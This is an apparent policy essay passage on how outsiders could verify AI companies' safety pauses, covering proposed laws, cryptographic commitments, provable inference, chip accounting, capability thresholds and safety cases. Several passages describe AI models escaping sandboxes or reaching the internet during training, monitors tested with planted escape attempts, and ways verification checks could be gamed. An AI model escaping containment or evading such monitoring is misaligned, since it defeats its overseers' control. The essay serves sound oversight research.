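The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, creates no legal duty. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei wrote that it recommended steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. An auditor might notice that a company had broken a pause, but a signatory that ignored the accord would face no penalty.

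Anthropic has moved towards binding rules. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers publish regular reports on their overall level of risk and engage at least one independent evaluator. Anthropic's full framework (2026) called for companies to disclose results, risks and incidents "on an ongoing basis", which would suit pauses better than a report due only when a model is released. Also in June, Amodei argued that the risks had become serious enough to justify going beyond transparency. He proposed rules like those for aircraft, with testing before release and the power to block unsafe systems.

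His November essay set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Compulsory embedded evaluators would help most with checking a pause, because a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by not inviting anyone in. Tech Trenches reported that a government agency or a licensed third party would do the testing. The speed limit includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. These proposals would give more people the access needed to check a pause, but that access would not oblige the company to announce one.

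Amodei wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as quoted by Mowshowitz, so that states could go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. But a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would, according to Tech Trenches, have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics thought this would displace parts of SB 53. Two days after the full text leaked, an Anthropic employee said that the company would revise that language. A weak federal law that overrode the states could prevent California from adding a duty to report pauses.

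The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) that companies voluntarily publish more about the science of AI progress and how far they have automated their own research. Congress would mandate disclosure only about risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the written principles that companies train their models to follow. Most of these mandatory disclosures would be public, but particularly sensitive information would go only to the government. The dates and terms of a safety pause would fit under risk management, so a law could require companies to disclose them without also forcing them to publish research methods.

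Fist and colleagues also described two federal bills from the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, as the state laws do, and incident reports within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would extend reporting to models that a company uses only internally, including a model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. The government could learn from such a report that the trigger for a pause had occurred, but it could not learn from either bill's required disclosures whether the company then paused.

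A legislature could close the gap with a short amendment. A developer that announced a pause would have to file a notice when the pause began and another when it ended, and promptly report any breach. A senior officer would sign each filing. The filings would make definite claims, to which the existing bans on false statements could apply. The developer would also have to preserve its training schedules and job logs. The five-year retention rule in California and New York applies to information cut from published documents, so a company can comply and still delete the logs an investigator would need.

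### Costs, misuse and leaks

Critics worry that disclosure rules favour large companies. Tech Trenches argued that government testing, embedded evaluators and a long waiting period are costs that Anthropic can carry after an $81 billion share offering, while a smaller developer trying to catch up would pay them "with a fraction of the money". This is a serious objection to the full set of proposals, but a weaker one to a duty to report pauses, because the company already has the dates and schedules. The revenue threshold in the state laws also spares most small companies. Lawfare noted that Amodei repeatedly stresses the need to reduce the burden on smaller firms away from the frontier.

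A duty that applied only to companies that pause could discourage them from pausing. A developer might continue a risky run to avoid the filings, or stop it and call the pause routine maintenance. Fist and colleagues wrote that good policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring every large developer to report confidentially when it starts or postpones a very large training run, whatever the reason. Developers that never pause would then have to file too, and officials would have a baseline for judging later claims of delay.

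Officials might also abuse what they learn. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Such an administration could use a confidential pause notice to press a company to resume, or to punish one it disliked. A law can specify what officials may ask for and let courts review their demands, but it cannot stop informal pressure. Publishing the basic dates of the pause would help more, because officials would have less private information to exploit. The technical evidence could still go to a regulator with no power over the company's government contracts.

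Governments also leak, and their computer systems attract spies. SB 53 restricts access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, but it allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. Confidentiality can fail even in an established system. Reuters saw Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus before the company published the final one, according to NDTV, though the draft could have come from the company, its banks or its lawyers as easily as from the regulator.

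The best protection is to keep the most sensitive material out of government files. A regulator that doubted a notice could send inspectors to the company to examine its schedules and job logs without taking copies, as embedded evaluators would.

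## The case for cryptographic and compute-based proof

An inspector who takes no copies away protects the company's secrets, but the public must then trust the company to show genuine records and the inspector to read them competently and report them honestly. Supporters of cryptographic proof want to replace as much of this trust as they can with mathematics that anyone can check, including a foreign government or a rival developer that would never believe an American evaluator.

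In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang draw on arms control to argue that agreements on dangerous technologies have usually been only as credible as the arrangements for checking them, and that the tools for checking AI must exist before governments start to negotiate. They name the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 without a verification system, as an exception. A limited pause by one company is a much smaller undertaking than a treaty, and the simplest tools would cost the company almost nothing.

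### Committing to a document without showing it

A cryptographic commitment is a short published code that fixes the content of a secret document. The formula is:

c = H(r, m)

Here m is the document, r is a long random number and H is a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a code of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the document produces a completely different code.

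Suppose a company wants to be able to prove later when it had planned to start a training run. It would take these steps:

1. It writes down its training schedule, m, which gives 10 November as the start of a run labelled "Run A".
2. It draws a random number r of 256 bits and stores it with the schedule.
3. It computes c = H(r, m) and publishes c on 1 October in a place where it cannot change the entry later, such as a newspaper or a log that somebody else runs.
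4. On 25 October it decides to delay Run A until January, and announces the pause.
5. In January it gives r and m to an evaluator, who computes H(r, m) and compares the result with the published c.

If the two codes match, the evaluator knows that this schedule existed on 1 October and that nobody has altered it since. To cheat, the company would have needed to find a second schedule and random number that produce the same c. The best known general method of finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 code is trial and error, which would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

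The random number r keeps the schedule secret. Without it, a rival who guessed the wording could compute the code for every possible start date and see which one matched. With r included, the rival would also have to guess its value, and there are 2^256 possibilities, far too many to try.

Commitments of this kind would have removed one doubt about Anthropic's November delay. If Anthropic had published a commitment to its schedule on the first of every month, an evaluator could now confirm that November was the plan without relying on edit histories that the company controls. The company would need to do this routinely because it may not know in advance that it will pause, and once it has decided to pause, it is too late to set the baseline. Without a fixed routine, a company could also publish codes for two schedules, one with a November start and one with a January start, and later open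 only the one that suited it. Requiring it to publish exactly one code a month and open every code for the period would prevent this.

A matching code proves that the document is unchanged, but not that it was accurate or complete. A company that expected to announce a pause in the autumn could have written an unrealistically early start date into its schedule in the summer. It may also have left out another run. An evaluator would still need chip reservations and staff interviews to test the schedule.

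### The precedent of nuclear declarations

Nuclear disarmament researchers have worked on the same problem. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a cryptographic escrow for treaty declarations, using North Korea as their example. A state may refuse to list its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations because an adversary could use the list to choose targets. Under the proposal, the state writes a complete declaration and commits to it at the start, then reveals it one part at a time as negotiations advance. Inspectors visit each site when its entry is revealed and check it against the declaration.

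The commitment stops the state from rewriting later entries after seeing how the inspections are going. The inspections test whether the entries are true, and if anyone finds a site missing from the declaration, the other side knows the declaration was incomplete. The escrow was only a proposal, but it shows how to divide the work of verification between cryptography and human inspectors.

An AI company could treat its job logs in the same way, arranging the entries in a Merkle tree so that it can reveal one and keep the others secret. Software computes a code from each entry and a random number unique to that entry. It then hashes these codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one code, called the root, remains. The company publishes the root every day. To prove later that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, it reveals that entry, its random number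 and about 20 other codes (2^20 is just over a million).

The evaluator would choose which jobs to open after the company had published the root. Picking random chip-hours and opening the jobs they belong to is better than picking random jobs, because a huge forbidden run might be one entry among thousands. If a forbidden run took up 20% of the logged chip-hours, 20 random picks would all miss it with probability 0.8^20, or about 1%. But the evaluator would still have to recognize a falsely labeled run, and no sample can include a job that the company left out of the log.

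### What FlashProve can prove

When a company opens a commitment, the evaluator sees the document, but a zero-knowledge proof could let the company convince anyone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), such proofs could become part of "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

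The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. For each reply, it then generates a proof that the committed model would give this reply to this question. To check the proof, a customer needs the commitment, the question and the reply, but not the weights.

Cryptographic proof is practical because checking a calculation can take far less computation than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. If two tables A and B each have 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying them directly takes 10^12 multiplications. To check a claimed product C, a verifier can draw a random column of numbers, x, and test whether A(Bx) = Cx, which takes 3 × 10^8 multiplications. If C is wrong and each number in x is drawn from a range of 2^64 values, the chance that the test misses the error is less than one in 10^19. FlashProve uses more elaborate random tests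 and masks the data so that the verifier learns nothing about the weights.

Anthropic and its academic collaborators tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that Meta has made available for download. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| **Speed of proving** | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
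| **Size of a proof** | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| **Time to check a proof** | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| **Commitment to the weights** | 39 minutes of preparation, good for about 16 million requests |
| **Overhead** | 72 times the chip time of ordinary processing across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). But proving a request still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing it, so a company that proved only one request in a hundred would need nearly as much chip time for the proofs as for processing all hundred requests. It could prove a sample of its replies, but hardly all of them.

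FlashProve also has limits that matter for a company with secrets to protect. Infobae noted that it handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a small part of their network for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and an observer who timed each proof might learn something about the weights. Its designers verified the protocol in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer, but they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

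Another limit is that FlashProve's proofs apply to a modified version of the model that customers normally use. Commercial services calculate with rounded decimals and usually choose each token partly at random, while the version FlashProve covers uses whole numbers and always picks the most likely token. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reported that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version at every position. This is unsurprising because the two versions prefer different tokens at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times if the differences were independent.

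Other designs have different weaknesses. Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies, including the random choice of words, but this takes 41 to 50 times as much computation as producing them. It is also not zero-knowledge, so a company that used it with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random parts of the calculation that a service actually runs. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation for every reply and still pass.

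### Why a proof about replies cannot prove a pause

FlashProve would do very little to help check a pause in training, although Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) suggested that regulators and auditors could use it to check a company's commitments about its computing capacity. A company could answer customers on 60,000 chips, attaching a valid proof to every reply, while another 40,000 chips pretrain the model it promised to delay. Every proof would pass because the replies did come from the committed model. The forbidden run would send no replies to customers, so there would be nothing to check.

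The proofs don't even show that the 60,000 chips were busy. Song points out that such a proof establishes that the provider holds a valid record of the calculation, but not which chip did it. A company could produce the record later on different machines.

FlashProve would be more useful for a pause in deployment. If a company promised to keep serving an older, approved model while it repaired a new one, customers could check that their replies came from the older model. The company could still use the new model internally, where nobody would ask for a proof.

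### Proofs about training runs

Outsiders need evidence about training itself to check a pause in training. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a system to provide it. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chips' memory, and developers would keep enough records to prove how they had trained the model in each snapshot. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could assemble a hidden cluster.

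The same year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud worked out how to check such training records. A developer would hand over its data, code and intermediate copies of the weights, and the verifier would rerun parts of the training and compare the results. Because a model fits data unusually well just after training on it, the verifier could also test whether the developer had used the data it listed. These methods caught many kinds of forged record in experiments. But the verifier had to see the data and the weights, which is what a company announcing a pause wants to avoid.

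Zero-knowledge proofs could solve that problem, but they seemed far too expensive. Shavit judged that the techniques of the time could not cope with long training runs on models with billions of weights, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a later estimate that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026 they proposed a cheaper design that proves only randomly chosen steps of a run:

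1. Before training, the developer publishes h = H(H(a) ‖ R(d) ‖ R(w)). Here a is the specification of the run, R(d) is the root of a Merkle tree built from the dataset, R(w) is the root for the starting weights, and ‖ means joining the codes end to end.
2. At every step of training, the developer publishes roots for six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the network.
3. A device belonging to an auditor records codes for the traffic between the computers.
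4. Once the developer can no longer change any of these records, the auditor picks steps at random. The developer recalculates them and proves in zero knowledge that the results agree with the specification, the published roots and the recorded traffic.

The auditor's device is needed because the developer produces all the other evidence. Without it, the developer could publish consistent records of a run that never took place. This would be a serious weakness during a limited pause, since a company could invent a small permitted run to explain what its chips were doing while they trained a forbidden model.

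Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, mostly from making the chips' calculations exactly repeatable. They cite an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2% for this on a model with 7 billion weights and eight chips, a tiny setup by the standards of a leading developer. They list 13 open problems and expect a usable proof of concept to take about 36 months. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, training spread over several data centres or RL training, and three of the six pauses of 2026 concerned RL training alone.

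If the design works, it could help most with the runs a pause allows. A developer could prove that a permitted run stayed under an agreed compute limit without disclosing the model's architecture. But a developer can only be challenged about runs it has declared.

### Accounting for every chip

A company can prove that it did some work by producing evidence of it, but to prove that it did not train a model, it has to rule out every chip it could have used. Outsiders therefore need to know the company's total computing capacity and how much of it the company used for permitted work.

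Let C be the chip-hours available during the pause, and P the chip-hours that the company can match to permitted jobs, idle time or repairs. The unexplained remainder is U = C − P. If the forbidden run needed F chip-hours and U is smaller than F, the company cannot have completed the run during the pause.

The company in the earlier example, which has 100,000 chips, could not explain 3.8 million of its 100.8 million chip-hours over six weeks. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, the missing time would allow about 5.5 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly one-eighteenth of the 10^26 operations at which the California and New York laws begin to apply, so the company cannot have secretly trained a model of that size. It could have started training one, but would have gained at most 1.6 days of its whole fleet's work. Many outsiders would probably accept that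 uncertainty in a six-week delay.

A stricter limit requires far more complete records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. The missing time would be long enough for five runs of that size. To enforce the ban, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

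Outsiders checking one company's pause would need a list of all the chips the company owns, rents or borrows, but they would not have to find every chip in the world. If the company left a rented cluster off its list, its own records would look complete, but suppliers' records could expose the omission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of chips, records of each change of owner, and identity checks on buyers of computing power. With such a registry, a checker could look up a company's chips without asking the company.

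Electricity records can help because chips need power to do large amounts of work. Scher and colleagues list power monitoring as one way to find undeclared data centres. Meter readings taken by the electricity supplier would also be good evidence of a complete shutdown. In a limited pause, though, permitted work may keep the data centre as busy as before, so its total power use may hardly change.

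It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would start by distinguishing training from inference. This is difficult with reinforcement learning because the model spends much of its training time attempting tasks, which involves the same calculations as answering customers. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips for this, and would give inspectors continuous physical access at first. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that automatically enforce a limit on training, but accept that not all of this hardware is ready.

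Confidential computing, which lets a chip sign a statement about the software it is running, can partly help with verification. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page by the research organization FAR.AI, notes that modern processors and some AI chips already support it. However, anyone who relies on the signature has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a signed statement from one chip provides no evidence about other chips the company didn't disclose.

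Proof can therefore replace only some of the trust needed. If a company publishes a proof, readers don't have to believe an evaluator's account of the secret data behind it, but they still have to believe whoever counted the chips, installed the recording device or read the meter. These are narrower things to trust than a company's general assurance, and several parties can repeat a count independently.

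### Which tools work now

| Tool | What it could show about a pause | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cryptographic commitment** | That a schedule or log has not changed since a given date | Ready to use |
| **Merkle tree** | That one entry belongs to a committed log, with the rest kept secret | Ready to use |
| **Chip and power records** | How much computing capacity is unexplained | Company and supplier records are usable; a global chip registry is only a proposal |
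| **Confidential computing** | Which software a particular chip ran | Available on some chips |
| **FlashProve** | That a committed model gave a particular reply | Research prototype |
| **Zero-knowledge proof of training** | That a declared run followed its specification and stayed below a limit | Design on paper, about three years from a proof of concept |
| **On-chip training limits** | That a chip did not exceed its permitted training | Proposed; not all ready to deploy |

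Ticong reported that the FlashProve code is an unmaintained research project and that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial Claude services. Customers therefore cannot yet use it to check anything about a Claude reply, even which model produced it.

Commitments need no further research. A company could publish one code a month for its training schedule and one a day for its job logs, and keep the documents and random numbers safe for a few years. OpenAI's September pause ended three weeks before the public heard of it. With these codes, an evaluator arriving in late October could have opened the logs for those 11 days and known that nobody had edited them since. If the company had lost the logs or refused to open them, the unopened codes would at least have shown outsiders which days it could not account for.

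## Stating triggers and resumption conditions that others can check

A company can use a cryptographic commitment to prove that it wrote down the terms of a pause in advance, but this is of little use if the terms are vague. Suppose a company promised to pause "if our models become too capable" and to resume "when we are confident in our safeguards". Outsiders could confirm that the wording hadn't changed, but they would have no way to show that the company had broken its promise.

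### Capabilities, incidents and shortfalls

A pause can start because a model has reached a dangerous capability, because an incident has happened, or because safeguards fall short of what the company requires. These triggers need different evidence and lead to different resumption conditions.

A company that pauses because its model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, will probably still have that model when the pause ends. The resumption condition therefore has to concern the safeguards around the model.

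An incident is easier for outsiders to confirm because it has a date and often involves someone outside the company. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, saw one of the 2026 incidents during its own tests. The company should define the trigger by what happened, such as "a model connected to a computer outside the written scope of its task". If the trigger is a "serious" incident, the company can decide afterwards that it was not serious. The natural condition for resuming is that the company has found and fixed the cause.

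Shortfalls in safeguards are the hardest to see, sometimes even for the company. According to a blog post on the security side of Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use, that it had not noticed earlier. A shortfall can start a pause only if someone measures the safeguard regularly. For example, a company could promise to pause RL training whenever its monitoring misses more than 1% of training sessions in a week, and an evaluator could inspect the weekly figures. Anthropic's November delay also came from a shortfall, because the company had raised its standard for alignment and security. Outsiders cannot measure that shortfall without knowing the standard.

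Some pauses have more than one trigger. OpenAI slowed its training in the summer of 2026 because of the Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Fixing the flaws behind the incident would not have made Astra less capable. A company with several triggers should give a resumption condition for each one and say whether it must meet all of them before resuming.

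### What a capability trigger has to state

For outsiders to check a capability trigger, the company has to publish six things before it runs the test:

1. **The capability**, described by what a person or a model could do with it.
2. **The test**, including the number and type of tasks and when the company will run it.
3. **How hard the testers will push the model to succeed.**
4. **The score** that counts as crossing the threshold.
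5. **The rule for uncertainty**, which applies when the result is too close to call.
6. **Who declares the result**, and how soon after the test.

The timing of the test matters because a company can only pause a training run that is in progress. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies typically schedule tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. If a company tested only before deployment, it might not discover that a model had crossed the threshold until training was finished.

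Testers call the third item elicitation. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky explained that a model may fail a test but succeed with different prompts, further training or more tools. He suggested giving the work to researchers experienced at getting the best performance from models, with enough time and resources. The difference can be large. A model that solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks with one attempt at each might solve 75 with ten attempts and better software. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could put little effort into elicitation. Companies should therefore state the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget per task, and whether testers removed the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

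A score can also be too high because, as Karnofsky noted, a model may have seen similar tasks in its training data and memorized how to solve them. Evaluators would need to know whether, when and where the tasks were first published.

### A score near the threshold

Suppose a company promises to pause if its model can pass 65% of a certain type of hacking task. It tests the model on 100 tasks, and the model passes 60. These tasks are only a sample of the tasks that the company could have set, so the model's true pass rate may be higher or lower. A common way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval:

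(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks passed (0.6), n is the number of tasks (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result runs from about 50% to 69%. The model has not crossed the threshold by its score, but the company cannot rule out that its true pass rate is above 65%. Whether the company must pause depends on its rule for uncertainty:

| Rule | Result with 60 passes | Fewest passes that start a pause |
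|---|---|---|
| **Pause if the score is 65% or more** | No pause | 65 |
| **Pause unless the whole interval is below 65%** | Pause | 56 |
| **Pause only if the whole interval is at or above 65%** | No pause | 75 |

All three companies in this table could truthfully announce a "65% threshold", but one would pause at 56 passes and another only at 75. A company that chooses its rule after seeing the score can choose whether to pause.

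The rule also affects how carefully a company tests. Under the second rule, a company has a reason to run more tasks, because a larger sample narrows the interval. If its model passed 240 of 400 tasks, the score would still be 60%, but the interval would run from about 55.1% to 64.7% and the company could continue development. Under the third rule, a company benefits from running fewer tasks, because its model could pass 17 of 20, or 85%, without triggering a pause.

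The second rule is the best of the three for a dangerous capability, though it will cause some unnecessary pauses. But the interval accounts only for chance in the selection of tasks, not for testers who did too little to draw out the model's abilities. Companies can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level they consider dangerous. Karnofsky described such a buffer, in which safeguards are required once tests suggest that a model is getting close to the dangerous capability.

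### OpenAI's finding on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. In effect it applied the second rule by acting before it had proof that the model had crossed the threshold. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model, so by its own judgement the precaution was not a false alarm.

The threshold comes from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework's definition of Critical refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many" well-defended systems. It gives no number of systems or test score, so two people could reasonably reach different verdicts from the same results.

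"Cannot rule out" is also too vague to be a rule on its own. No finite test can rule out a capability, so a company that applied the phrase literally would have to treat every model as Critical. In practice, it has to decide how much doubt is enough to treat a model as Critical. OpenAI could make the rule checkable by stating that it will treat a model as Critical unless it is 95% confident that the model would score below a specified level on a specified test.

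### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic would cross one of its thresholds when AI sped up the company's own research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Crossing the threshold does not itself start a pause, because Anthropic's narrower pledge also depends on what its competitors can do.

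Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup at less than double. Anthropic was less confident in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that calling the result roughly two would have told readers more.

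METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. A company should therefore report the crossing of a threshold separately from its view of the danger, because if it waits until it considers the danger serious, the report comes too late to be an early warning.

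Anthropic's public statement probably reported its central estimate accurately, but its threshold had no rule for handling uncertainty. Anthropic was more cautious elsewhere in the same risk report. Webull reported that the company was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for helping people to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty, although it thought its existing arguments would probably still support the lower rating. A reader could not have predicted from these decisions what Anthropic would do when its research speedup came out just below two.

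There was also no simple test to settle the matter. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated: models scored so close to the top that the tests could no longer show much improvement. Research ability is getting harder to measure even with public models, according to the full title of a November report by METR staff, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR therefore relied partly on Anthropic's benchmark index. Brinsa notes that METR's estimate of 1.9 could range from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

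The philosopher Toby Ord argued that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he put the speedup at about 1.4 times. In a reply reported by Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the test scores. Both points are reasonable, and outsiders have no good way to decide between them without seeing the redacted evidence.

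The three rules from the example don't all give the same result when applied to the index. METR's central estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would have crossed the threshold under the cautious rule, because the interval includes two, but not under the rule that uses only the central estimate or the one that requires the whole interval to be above the threshold. If Anthropic had published the measure, the comparison period and the rule in advance, METR could have announced the result without a debate about what "a factor of 2" meant.

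Anthropic later changed its position. Rodriguez reported that the company wrote in its latest share-offering filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models, but said only that it was evaluating the implications. On 5 November, in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish had promised to publish within weeks Anthropic's own analysis of where it stood against its policy. For a pause, a company would need to attach a deadline and an action to the declaration. Otherwise, it could acknowledge that it had crossed the threshold and continue as before.

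Companies may also change a threshold after crossing it. In his post on the August risk report, thezvi wrote that he expected Anthropic or another leading developer to modify or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crossed it and the crossing seemed harmless. He also expected them to act if a model was obviously risky but had technically not crossed. He still wanted companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count. This could lead to some pointless pauses, but a company that can excuse any crossing it considers harmless in effect still decides for itself whether to pause.

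### Describing a dangerous test without publishing it

If a company published its tests for hacking or weapons, it could teach people how to cause harm, and future models could learn the answers. It can describe the tests without doing either. A public description might read:

> The test has 120 tasks. In each one, the model must find and exploit an unknown flaw in software on an isolated machine. Experienced security professionals solved 70% of the tasks, with a limit of 20 hours each. The model had ten attempts per task and standard hacking tools, and it had not been trained to refuse. We treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole 95% interval for its pass rate is below 40%.

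A reader can judge from this invented example how difficult the test is and how hard the company pushed the model, without an attacker learning anything about the flaws. The company should withhold the tasks, the solutions, the model's attempts and any prompts that overcame its refusals. It should also be careful with partial scores. If it reported that a model could help with every stage of making a weapon except one, a malicious group would know which expert it still had to recruit.

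Biological tests can also use harmless substitutes. Karnofsky described laboratory studies in which people attempt tasks that resemble the hardest parts of producing a weapon, using a pathogen that cannot spread between humans. A company could publish more about such a study, unless the substitute clearly revealed the real pathogen. He also proposed having human experts advise the participants in place of an AI model, to find out where expert help matters most. Testers could then turn the experts' conversations into quick automated questions. The company could publish the number of questions and the experts' scores without publishing the questions.

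The company can publish a cryptographic commitment to the tasks and scoring rules beforehand to reassure readers that it will not replace the test with an easier one. An evaluator or a government testing body could examine the tasks privately and report whether they match the description. It could also run the test itself, ideally with a few tasks that the company has never seen.

### Four ways to end a pause

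The easiest resumption condition to check is a date. If a company promises not to start a run before 5 January, an evaluator can look in the job logs for an earlier start. Amodei proposed a condition of this kind, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, called the estimate highly uncertain and recommended a longer period.

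A waiting period needs a clear start date. METR's study of Anthropic used the date each model became available to most employees, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful dates in the assessment. An evaluator could compare it with the date training finished to see how soon staff began using a model. If they had access within a day, the evaluator would need to examine what they used it for.

A company that pauses until a set date can resume without having fixed anything, so a measured standard is better because it requires evidence. For example, a company could promise to resume only after its monitoring had caught every one of 300 planted escape attempts. Monitoring that missed 1% of attempts would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching all 300. Passing this test would therefore give the company reasonable grounds to claim a miss rate below 1% for attempts of that kind. But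 a real model might try something the test didn't include, so a company could meet its standard and still have another incident, as OpenAI did in September.

A company could also give an outsider the power to approve the restart. This would deal with the conflict of interest that arises when a company judges its own readiness, as companies did in all six pauses of 2026. But an evaluator can withhold approval freely only if it does not depend on the company for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out that company policies still determine how much access groups such as METR get. The outsider also needs a published standard to apply, because otherwise readers would have to rely on its private judgement instead of the company's.

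Most of the 2026 pauses ended when the company was satisfied. Nobody can show that a company was not satisfied, so nobody can show that it broke this condition. The condition does let a company respond to problems it didn't foresee when it wrote its other conditions. A company can keep that flexibility by using its own judgement only to lengthen a pause. It would promise to resume no earlier than a stated date, and only after it had met a measured standard and an evaluator had confirmed the result. It could then wait longer if it was still worried.

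### Safety cases

When a decision to resume depends on more evidence than a single score can capture, a company can write a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to development, including training, and argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

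Suppose a company has paused RL training because a model reached the internet. Its safety case might begin with the claim that a model in the repaired environment is very unlikely to reach the internet unnoticed. Three smaller claims could support it:

- The environment contains the model. An outside team spent 200 hours trying to get out and failed.
- The monitoring would notice an escape. It caught all 300 planted attempts.
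- Staff would respond in time. They stopped the training within 30 minutes in every drill.

The company could publish this argument and the results while withholding its network's design. A critic could then dispute a particular step, for example by arguing that the outside team had less skill than the model. OpenAI offered no such argument when it restarted its largest run in August.

Outsiders can reject a safety case without proof of danger. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rejected Anthropic's February argument about automated research without such proof. If a company had made restarting conditional on a favourable review, a rejection like that would have kept the pause in force.

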